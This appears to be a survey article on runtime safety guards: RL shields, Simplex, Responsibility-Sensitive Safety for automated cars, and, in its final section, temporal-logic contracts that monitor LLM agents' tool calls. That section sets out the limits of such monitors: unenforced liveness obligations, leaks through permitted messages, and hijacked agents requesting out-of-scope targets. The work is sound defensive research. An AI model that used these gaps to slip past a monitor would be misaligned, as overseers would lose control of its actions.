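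- **Driving.** A simulated car learned to circle a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster.
- **Seaquest.** In this Atari game, the shield decided when a submarine had to surface for oxygen and when it was not allowed to. It prevented every violation and made no difference to learning.
- **The water tank.** Agents with and without a shield reached the best policy, but the shielded ones did so much sooner.

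Each shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. The absence of violations was expected, since the correctness proof rules them out when the world model is accurate, and the grid-world models were exact. The experiments are more informative about learning speed, which improved in most cases, probably in part because the agents lost less time to disasters. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, since experience of unsafe states sometimes helps an agent generalise.

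### Simplex and a flight test

Control engineers have used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, since the late 1990s. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. It was originally designed for testing new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The monitor switches to the safe controller when danger approaches. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the monitor can switch back once the system is safe and stable.

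A shield for the tank requires the whole game, whereas a Simplex monitor requires only the set of states from which one particular backup controller can recover. That makes Simplex practical for machines with too many states to enumerate. But a Simplex monitor has to intervene before the system reaches any states from which only a more capable controller could recover.

Engineers recently flew a variant of this design on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a program that repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from its current state x. It computes

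h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for 0 ≤ θ ≤ T },

where φ_b(θ, x) is the predicted state θ seconds into the manoeuvre and h is the margin to the nearest limit. The term h_b is the margin by which the aircraft ends up inside a small region where the manoeuvre can keep it safe indefinitely. If h_I(x) is at least zero, the aircraft can still recover. As the value approaches zero, the program blends more and more of the backup manoeuvre into the commands, which avoids an abrupt handover.

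In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the program kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and airspace, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier simulation of the VISTA in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the aircraft under a related safety filter. Such a filter treats human and network pilots alike because it uses only their commands, but a network might give sequences of commands that no test pilot would try.

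Aircraft standards already allow this approach. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), developers can use run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for a complex function. Its worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot.

### Why trust might move to the guard

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a general argument for this approach. A commercial aircraft should suffer no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and still more than a century with a thousand copies running at once.

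Classical assurance fills this gap with knowledge of the design. Engineers examine how the system works, why it should be safe and whether the implementation matches the design. If that gives them high confidence that the system contains no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. Ten thousand hours of testing might then support a prediction for the 100,000 hours that a new fleet flies in its first year. If that year passes without failure, it supports the prediction for the next.

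Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can examine a learned component in this way, because its behaviour comes from training and its workings are too opaque to understand in detail. They therefore want the safety case to rely as far as possible on conventional guards around the component, which engineers can understand and verify, rather than on the component itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) also recommends a Simplex layer for systems that cannot yet be completely verified.

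The ACAS Xu proofs count against part of this argument, because verifiers proved facts about networks that nobody understood. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that such work has scaled only to relatively simple systems, and that robustness to small changes in an image is not the property that matters. Their second objection seems strong, because a self-driving car has to perceive the road accurately and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian as a condition on pixels.

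In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) took the other approach. They built a safety argument for neural networks that align an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The argument connects the networks' training data, accuracy and robustness to hazards for the whole aircraft. They consider the results promising, but the system is hypothetical, so they have not yet had to persuade a regulator to accept the argument.

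Perception is also the main difficulty for guards. A guard can use a conventional navigation system to check whether a drone has left its permitted airspace, but a guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from machine learning. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a woman walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never determined her path. Even a shield with a perfect model of braking would have received the same useless information. The Seaquest shield avoided this problem because it read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image.

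Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a simple emergency braking system as a guard that needs no machine learning, but it would miss many hazards and brake abruptly. They also suggest changing the task, for instance by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex design to perception, with learned and safety components that cooperate.

### When the world model leaves out a move

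Suppose the water tank develops a leak, and the outflow can now reach 2 litres per second. The agent closes the valve at level 4, which the shield permits. One second later the level is 2, and after another second the tank is empty, but the three-second rule still keeps the valve shut.

The shield has not broken its guarantee, which covers only environments that match the world model. In the safety game, Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count any move that the model rules out as a win for the agent. The payment contract has the same gap, because it required nothing of the component after a caller sent a negative amount. A monitor could at least detect the mismatch here, because the level fell by two litres in a second, which is impossible in the model. Könighofer and colleagues note that designers need a fallback for unexpected states, such as braking or landing. For the tank, the fallback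 might be to open the valve at once and accept the wear.

Adding the leak to the world model does not help. Even with the valve open, the inflow may be 1 litre per second and the outflow 2, so the environment can drain the tank from any level. The algorithm marks every state as dangerous, so no shield exists. This happens even if a large leak is very unlikely, because a safety game treats every possible move as one an opponent might choose.

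Probabilistic shields, which Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, take likelihood into account. The world model now gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let xₕ(s) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps. It is 1 if s is unsafe. For other states, x₀(s) = 0 and

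xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′), summed over all s′.

The shield permits an action if the lowest achievable risk after taking it is at most some threshold ε. This risk has to be calculated over a finite number of steps, because over unlimited time even a very rare accident becomes almost certain if it can happen at any moment.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated delivery drone that wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing off course. They looked 20 steps ahead and tested thresholds (ε) of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. With ε = 0, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it learned faster and earned more reward than with ε = 0 or no shield.

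However, the threshold does not limit the total risk of a mission. In another example from Könighofer and colleagues, ε is 0.1 and an agent chooses four times in a row between a harmless action and one with a 10 percent chance of disaster. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the harmless one afterwards. An agent that takes the risk all four times has a 34 percent chance of disaster. A stricter method would track the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues describe such methods as conservative and hard to compute.

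Some shields can also lower the threshold when the agent starts to approach unsafe regions and raise it as the agent becomes more skilled. But the convergence proof assumes a fixed shield, so it doesn't directly cover an agent whose shield keeps changing.

Other researchers build the shield from data. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), the agent starts with a set of safe states and actions, and the shield grows as the method certifies larger sets. The system must already stay inside the initial set with a probability of at least 1 − ε at each step. If ε is 0.01, the guaranteed probability of staying inside for 100 steps is only about 37 percent. The method reduces the need for a complete model at the start, but someone still has to supply the first safe set.

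### How far shields scale

The time needed to compute a shield depends on the world model and the specification, not on the controller, so a network with a billion weights is no harder to shield than a small one. This is a large advantage over the verifiers used on ACAS Xu. For a safety game, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows quickly as components are added. One tank with 100 levels has 100 possible states, while five such tanks have ten billion combinations of levels, before counting the valves.

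Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may require far more. Designers can keep models small by leaving out details that do not affect safety, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the heater. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that automates the whole process, including the world model, and demonstrates it on grid worlds with lava and a pursuer.

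Shields are harder to compute when the agent cannot observe the full state. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, a basic version of this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm's worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces computing time by splitting the model into parts and working on them in parallel, but concludes that shielding still needs to scale better. Most verification problems are undecidable when several agents act independently, which means that no algorithm can solve every case.

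Road traffic combines all of these difficulties, with continuous motion, hidden road users and many independent drivers. Engineers can derive a safe distance from the physics of braking and prescribe what the car must do when the actual gap is shorter, instead of enumerating states to compute a shield.

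## A formal safe-distance rule for automated driving

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules about how much room an automated car must keep around itself and what it must do when it has too little. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They thought, as Bloomfield and Rushby later did, that testing alone would take far too long to show that a car is safe. They also thought that testing would have to start over if even one line of the car's planning software changed.

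RSS constrains how the car behaves on the road but not how its software works. While the distances to other road users are safe, the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may issue any command, so it can be a neural network that nobody understands. Once a distance becomes unsafe, the car has to make a "proper response", which in the simplest case means braking at a stated minimum rate. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, fits this into the Simplex architecture, where the monitor checks whether the distances are safe and the backup controller carries out the proper response.

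The rules formalise five pieces of common sense: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The formula for the first rule and its proof take only a few lines.

### Deriving the distance

Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane, the rear car at speed v_r and the front car at speed v_f. In the worst case RSS considers, the front car brakes at the maximum rate, b_max, until it stops. The rear car starts braking after a reaction time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a_max. It is then guaranteed to brake at a rate of at least b_min.

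- While reacting, the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a_max ρ.
- A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v covers v²/2b before it stops, so the rear car covers another (v_r + a_max ρ)²/2b_min.
- The front car covers v_f²/2b_max.

The rear car stops in time if the initial gap exceeds the difference between the two stopping distances:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½ a_max ρ² + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max}.

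Comparing where the cars stop is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the front car is slower than the rear car, it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 3 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 m while reacting and 124 m while braking, and the front car covers 56 m. The minimum distance is about 83 m. Changing one parameter at a time gives:

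| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Guaranteed braking of 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| Hardest braking of 10 m/s² | 94 m |
| Reaction time of 1 s | 111 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |

### Who should choose the numbers

The required gap depends heavily on the rear car's guaranteed braking rate because that car's braking distance is the largest term in the formula. Raising the rate from 4 to 6 m/s² shortens the braking distance by a third, or 41 m, which halves the required gap because the other terms stay the same. If cars are five metres long and keep exactly the minimum distance, one lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour at the lower rate and 2,300 at the higher one.

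The higher rate also assumes that the car's brakes, tyres and road surface allow it. Suppose a car follows 42 m behind another, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. This is model error, as with Ariane 5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow, so the car needs information about the road's condition.

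b_max is an assumption about how hard the car in front will brake, and the rear car cannot inspect that car's brakes. A high value makes the assumption more reliable but spreads traffic out. Because the rear car relies on b_max, RSS also forbids the front car from braking harder than that, even in an evasive manoeuvre. A low value lets cars follow more closely, but it could prevent a car from using its full braking power to avoid hitting someone ahead.

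Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but measurements cannot settle how much risk to accept in exchange for shorter queues, which is a public choice even if a manufacturer makes it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

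### From one emergency to a whole journey

The formula covers a single braking manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extended it to a whole journey by induction:

1. The rule forbids a stopped car to move off while its distance is unsafe, so every journey begins at a safe moment.
2. After a safe moment, either the distance stays safe for ever and no collision happens, or there is a first moment at which it becomes unsafe.
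3. At that moment the gap has only just reached d_min, so the car can still react and brake without hitting the car in front.
4. The car brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe distance before moving off. Either way it returns to a safe moment, and the argument continues from step 2.

As with a shield, retraining the planner does not affect the proof, but the company has to ensure that the car measures the distance correctly and that the braking response overrides the planner in time.

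In contract notation, A contains the runs in which the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses, and G contains those in which the rear car does not hit the front car. Each car is part of the other cars' environment, so it relies on them to keep within these limits and must do so itself. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that no collisions happen if all road users respond properly, a result they called "utopia".

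If only one car complies with RSS, it is guaranteed never to cause a collision, but it can still be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot escape if the cars on both sides swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a car could obey a rule against ever being in that position only by staying parked. Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response, so a compliant car is by definition not responsible. The proof also shows that, when nothing blocks anyone's view, every collision involves at least one road user who did not comply.

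### Several lanes and hidden road users

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards another alongside it has to stop drifting, and a car that closes in on another in its own lane has to brake. For two cars approaching head-on, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder.

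A car works out its response to each road user separately and then obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of road users, whereas the number of states in a shield's world model grows exponentially. The method works only if the responses never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, this could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front.

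When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must veer into the next lane if that lane is clear, even when doing so breaks a rule about lane markings.

RSS lets a car assume a maximum speed for road users it cannot see, with a higher maximum for traffic that has priority. Without this assumption, the car would have to allow for a vehicle travelling at any speed behind every building, and could never join a main road. The car may also assume that the driver in front is keeping a safe distance from the next vehicle.

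That last assumption can leave a crash with nobody to blame. Suppose a van swerves at the last moment around a stopped car, and the car following the van cannot stop or swerve in time. The following driver was entitled to assume that the van had kept a safe distance, and the stopped car did nothing wrong. The van broke the rules but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that responsibility is unclear in this case. Their proof that no collisions happen if everyone complies still holds, because the van did not comply.

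### IEEE 2846

In April 2022 IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions behind rules such as RSS (IEEE, 2022). For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviours of other road users that a safety model must at least take into account, and it describes how to check whether a model does so. The standard does not require RSS, and a companion paper applies the assumptions to several safety models.

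Mobileye's influence on the standard is a fair concern because its parent company, Intel, employed the working group's chair, Jack Weast. In slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, Weast had presented RSS as a technology-neutral benchmark for regulators and described the unwritten rules of the road as culturally dependent. After he stepped down in 2022, employees of Waymo and Uber served as acting chair and secretary (IEEE, 2022). Rival companies therefore had a say in the standard's development, although this does not make it a public decision.

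The standard specifies which behaviours a developer has to consider but does not set their values, which are hard to choose. A later document, IEEE 3321-2024, recommends ways to find values or ranges that suit different performance targets. The IEEE working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

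IEEE lists 2846 as an active standard with an amendment, 2846a-2025, whose stated scope keeps both of these limits. An IEEE standard has no legal force unless a law or contract adopts it. The standard therefore falls short of the 2017 proposal by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who asked regulators to set the values.

The distance formula is also used in testing. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Mansion and colleagues used it to define dangerous situations from an international standard for testing automated vehicles. A tester can also score a drive by how far each gap exceeded or fell short of d_min. Hasuo points out that a score based only on the smallest gap ignores speed, although three metres is ample in a car park and very little on a motorway.

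### Fitting the numbers to recorded traffic

Researchers have looked for suitable values in recordings of ordinary driving. Hasuo quotes one set from a calibration study by Xu, Wang and Wu: a reaction time of 0.3 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², guaranteed braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². At 30 m/s, these values give a distance of about 70 m.

*SafeCast* (2025) uses RSS in a system that predicts how other vehicles will move. It sets a reaction time of 0.8 s for motorways, which would lengthen the 83 m in the worked example to 100 m. Limits on acceleration and braking vary with the weather, road, vehicle and driver, so the system estimates them from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles. The aim is to make the predictions more realistic and less cautious.

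Recordings show how people usually drive, which seems a sensible basis for prediction, but a guarantee must also cover unusual braking. A driver who has braked gently for the past ten minutes may still brake as hard as possible when a child runs out, and the formula has to allow for that. Even with recordings, someone has to decide how rare a braking manoeuvre must be before a car may ignore it, and whether people's usual following distances are safe enough to copy.

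### Manoeuvres with a goal

A car that obeys the rules on the motorway may never get where it needs to go. If it has to pull over at a particular spot on the hard shoulder and there is traffic in the lane between, a car that only avoids collisions could stay in its lane until it has passed the spot.

Hasuo and others therefore extended RSS to manoeuvres with a goal. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the logic they used, whose statements have the form

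{A} α {B} : S.

If A is true when manoeuvre α starts, then B is true when it ends, and S is true throughout. For pulling over, B is the condition that the car has stopped at the right spot, and S is the condition that it hasn't collided with anything. A and B are a precondition and a postcondition, as in Meyer's method, but here they apply to a machine that moves continuously.

The logic lets engineers join manoeuvres. If α takes the car from A to B, and β takes it from B to C, then α followed by β takes it from A to C. For pulling over, they work backwards from the goal. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop, so with 100 m of hard shoulder left it must arrive at no more than about 28 m/s. That limit becomes part of the goal of the preceding lane change, which restricts how much the car may speed up to merge ahead of another vehicle. If no safe way of merging also meets the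 limit, the car must not start the manoeuvre from there.

These longer proofs leave more room for human error. In 2022 Hasuo noted that the existing rules had only pen-and-paper proofs, which a machine could not check. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise rule, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. It also translated the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, so that researchers could test it in a simulator and measure where the simulated cars departed from the model's assumptions.

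Each set of rules still covers only one kind of scenario, and there are many kinds. Hasuo considers partial coverage worthwhile because the backup controller can apply whatever rules exist and leave the rest to the planner. This is reasonable engineering, but the guarantee does not hold in unusual situations, where a learned planner may also have had the least training.

### Caution, blame and perception

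Critics worry that worst-case rules make cars too cautious. At 30 m/s, a car takes 2.8 seconds to cover a gap of 83 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked that highway drivers commonly keep much less than 45 m at that speed, and they wanted RSS to avoid the overly defensive driving that confuses people and blocks traffic. They reply in part that an automated car can react faster and brake harder than a typical human driver, so regulators could give it different parameters. Hasuo mentions work that allows swerving as well as braking, which shortens the required distance when there is room to swerve. These changes help, but the distance cannot shrink very far while the rule assumes that the rear car may brake much more gently than the car in front.

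Another question is who should define blame, since Mobileye has an obvious interest in the answer. When it launched RSS, *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (Vision Systems Design, 2017) reported the promise of a car that "does not cause accidents for which it can be blamed". Under RSS, the car is not responsible if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when it is too close to stop. Many people would agree, but a court might still expect a driver to slow down beside a group of children at the kerb.

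Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as an interpretation of the "duty of care", the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. They say a sound interpretation has to match how people understand that duty, and they accept that its meaning changes over time and that courts clarify it case by case. No proof can show that the formulas match that understanding. Hasuo concedes that he argues only informally that the braking response is responsible, because the five principles have no formal definition. RSS does state limits that a court or regulator can examine and reject, which is harder to do with a planner's weights. Compliance then counts as evidence of careful driving, but fault remains a legal question.

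The objection about perception is harder to answer. The formula treats positions and speeds as known. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 10 percent in the worked example, d_min is about 12 m too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described a worse case, in which a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the car misjudges that vehicle's position by 5 m, less than 4 percent of the distance, it can place the vehicle at the roadside instead of in its own lane and fail to brake.

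"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" treats sensing separately, requiring at least two independent systems to detect every object. If each system misses an object once in 30,000 encounters and their failures are independent, both miss it only about once in a billion. The paper claims that such a design could reach its target of one death in a billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving as evidence. This depends on the systems rarely failing together, but heavy rain or an unfamiliar object might cause both to fail at once. Other researchers have tried to build measurement errors into the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distances, or to use a neural network's own confidence scores. Both approaches need a trustworthy estimate of how wrong the perception might be, which has to come from testing the network because the proof about braking doesn't cover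 perception errors.

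## Temporal contracts on an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent built on a large language model acts mainly through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, such as "refund $50 to account 12". A program placed between an agent and its tools receives the name and arguments of each call exactly, whereas a self-driving car has to estimate where other vehicles are. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) used this exact information to supervise agents with contracts like those Benveniste and colleagues had developed for aircraft and cars.

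ContrAgent checks each of an agent's tool calls against a library of contracts before the tool runs. It can also grade a recording of a finished session against the same contracts. It doesn't use the model's weights or reasoning, so it works even when outsiders cannot inspect the agent or nobody can understand it.

### From a session to a formula

ContrAgent turns a session into a trace with one position for each action the agent takes. It adds each tool result to the record of the call that produced it. It also keeps counters, such as the number of refunds so far, and facts, such as the customer's identity.

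The contracts describe the trace using predicates, which are fixed tests that need no language model. Some test the agent's actions, for example whether it called a particular tool, whether an argument is within a numeric limit, or how often it has made a call. Others test the agent's environment, for example what a tool returned or which permissions the caller holds. A contract's assumption may use only environment predicates, while its guarantee may use both kinds.

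Temporal operators combine the predicates into requirements on a whole session. The water-tank shield used two of these operators, G and X, for runs that never end. An agent's session is finite, so ContrAgent uses linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), in which every formula is either true or false of a finished session.

| Formula | Reading | When it is true at a given position |
|---|---|---|
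| G p | always p | p holds here and at every later position |
| F p | eventually p | p holds here or at some later position before the session ends |
| X p | next p | there is a next position, and p holds there |
| p U q | p until q | q holds here or later, and p holds at every position before that |

G(transfers ≤ 2) limits the agent to two transfers. The formula ¬refund U approve forbids refunds before an approval, but it also requires an approval to happen. A contract that should allow sessions with neither a refund nor an approval has to add G ¬refund as an alternative, which gives (¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund.

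### A refund of $50

One of Xiao and colleagues' examples is a contract for a customer-service agent. It requires an approval, forbids refunds before the approval, and limits each refund to $42. It makes no assumption about the environment. One way to write the guarantee is

(¬refund U approve) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42).

Like the water-tank rules, every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton. The automaton for this guarantee needs three states: "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated". An approval moves it from "not yet approved" to "approved". A refund before approval, or a refund above $42 at any time, moves it to "violated", and it stays there.

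ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that the session still has to satisfy and rewrites it after each event, instead of building the whole automaton in advance. For example, an approval makes the first half of the formula true, so only the limit on amounts remains. A $50 refund then makes the rest false. The time per event does not grow with the length of the session.

After each event, a contract has one of three verdicts. FAIL means the agent has broken the guarantee and nothing later can repair it. IDLE means the environment has irreparably broken the assumption. ACTIVE covers everything else, including sessions in which the agent still has something to do.

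| Event | Verdict | ContrAgent's response | Final verdict if the session stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up the order | ACTIVE | allows it | FAIL, because there is no approval |
| The agent obtains approval | ACTIVE | allows it | ACTIVE |
| The agent proposes a $50 refund | FAIL | blocks it before any money moves | – |
| The agent proposes a $42 refund | ACTIVE | allows it | ACTIVE |

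When ContrAgent blocks a call, it removes the call from the monitored trace and sends the agent a message naming the contract and, where possible, suggesting what to do instead. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or refer it to a person.

If the blocked call stayed in the monitor's history, the automaton would remain in the "violated" state and reject the $42 refund too. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes attempts from completed effects for this reason. An audit log should keep the attempt, but the gate has to check each new request against completed effects only. Resetting the monitor after every rejection would be a poor substitute, because it would also erase the approval.

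After one approval, the refund contract allows the agent to issue any number of $42 refunds to any account. Adding G(refunds ≤ 1) and a predicate requiring the account to be the customer's would fix this specification error.

### When the environment breaks the assumption

Suppose that a separate policy service now sets the refund limit. The contract assumes that the service always returns a valid limit and guarantees that refunds stay within it. If the service returns an error, the recorded session gets the verdict IDLE even if the agent then refunds $500, just as the payment contract required nothing more after a negative amount. But the report names the failed assumption, so the operator knows to check the policy service as well as the agent.

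During a live session, ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that violates an assumption, although this cannot undo anything the tool has already done. If an assumption concerns the future, such as that a manager will eventually reply, fault may remain undetermined until the session ends.

Contracts can also conflict. Xiao and colleagues look for conflicts by testing whether any trace satisfies all the assumptions and guarantees. This test finds a conflict between a contract that requires an approval in every session and one that forbids approvals. It would miss a conflict between "after a complaint, the next action is a refund" and "after a complaint, the next action is a fraud check", because a session without complaints satisfies both. If a customer complained, ContrAgent would reject every action the agent proposed.

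### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider, who had helped to define safety and liveness in the 1980s, later worked out what a monitor can enforce. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that see only the steps a system has taken so far and can only halt it. He showed that they can enforce nothing but safety properties:

1. The monitor has to judge each run on its own, because it cannot see the other runs that the system might have produced.
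2. It cannot let an unacceptable beginning pass in the hope that the run will end well, because the system might stop at any moment.
3. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps.

Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety property.

Schneider gave the example of a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

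There are also safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. It cannot enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds, because time keeps passing after it halts the system. Similarly, if the payment component breaks the rule that it must pay every valid invoice within thirty days, the monitor can report the violation on day thirty-one but cannot prevent it.

Later researchers studied more powerful monitors. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a monitor that can both suppress and insert actions can enforce some liveness properties. For example, a monitor that could send emails itself could ensure that a confirmation follows every refund.

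ContrAgent prompts the agent to perform the actions a contract requires. If a contract says that the next action after a refund must be a log entry, ContrAgent tells the agent this and rejects any other action. The agent can still end the session without writing the entry. If the contract only requires a confirmation eventually, as in G(refund → F confirm), no unfinished trace can violate it, so the verdict stays ACTIVE. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any pending obligations. If the agent does not respond, the verdict becomes FAIL, but the refund has already been paid.

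A monitor can guarantee safety properties for any agent. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves this for agents that test websites for security flaws, even if an attacker has taken control of the agent. Suppose a client has authorised tests of example.com and its subdomains, and a page there redirects the agent to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the request for the original page but blocks the request to admin.example-corp.com, regardless of why the agent made it. The proof assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, and whoever deploys the agent has to ensure this. It does not cover liveness or information hidden in the content of permitted messages.

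One of Ferrando's conditions for preventing harm is that the monitor must check and release each action before it checks the next. Otherwise, if the payment wrapper checks two €600 requests before either payment has gone through, it may find each within the €1,000 limit and approve both.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Suppose a customer-service agent must not reveal whether the fraud team has flagged an account. If it promises a two-day refund to every customer whose account is not flagged, then telling a customer that a refund will take five days reveals that the account is flagged. Nobody can detect this leak from one session, so no single trace can refute the requirement.

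*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a set of acceptable systems, each described by all the traces it can produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces. Noninterference, for example, is a hyperproperty requiring that removing the commands of users with access to secrets does not change what other users observe. Checking one trace for noninterference therefore means finding out whether the system could also produce another.

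Blocking actions can even break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily each time, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing runs until the system always outputs the secret bit makes it leak, even though every remaining run was acceptable before. A contract that blocks refunds on flagged accounts could likewise reveal the flag to the customer.

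*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys newer logics for these requirements and algorithms for monitoring them. A simpler approach is to enforce a stricter safety property, such as forbidding the agent to send any message after it reads a confidential file. This prevents some leaks but also blocks harmless messages.

### A live test with written procedures

Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software. Sponsio promotes that software as an alternative to language-model judges and other enforcement tools, so the company has a commercial interest in the results. ContrAgent's code is public, so others can check the results.

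The live test used SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests in seven areas, including banking, healthcare and hotels. Each area has a written procedure, and each task has a label marking whether the procedure permits the customer's goal. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each area.

| Condition | Completed permitted tasks | Correctly blocked forbidden tasks | Added time per task |
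|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rise from 32 to 98 percent exaggerates the benefit of ContrAgent, because the first agent had not been told the rules. ContrAgent blocked only slightly more forbidden tasks than an agent with the procedure in its prompt, but the agent under ContrAgent completed far more permitted ones. The difference in completion was largest for long procedures. With ten or more constraints, the prompted agent completed 18 percent of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them.

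ContrAgent's verdicts do not depend on the agent's ability. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the correct-blocking rate fell from 94 to 45 percent for the prompted agent but stayed at 98 percent under ContrAgent. Task success under ContrAgent still fell from 90 to 68 percent, because a monitor does not make the agent better at its task.

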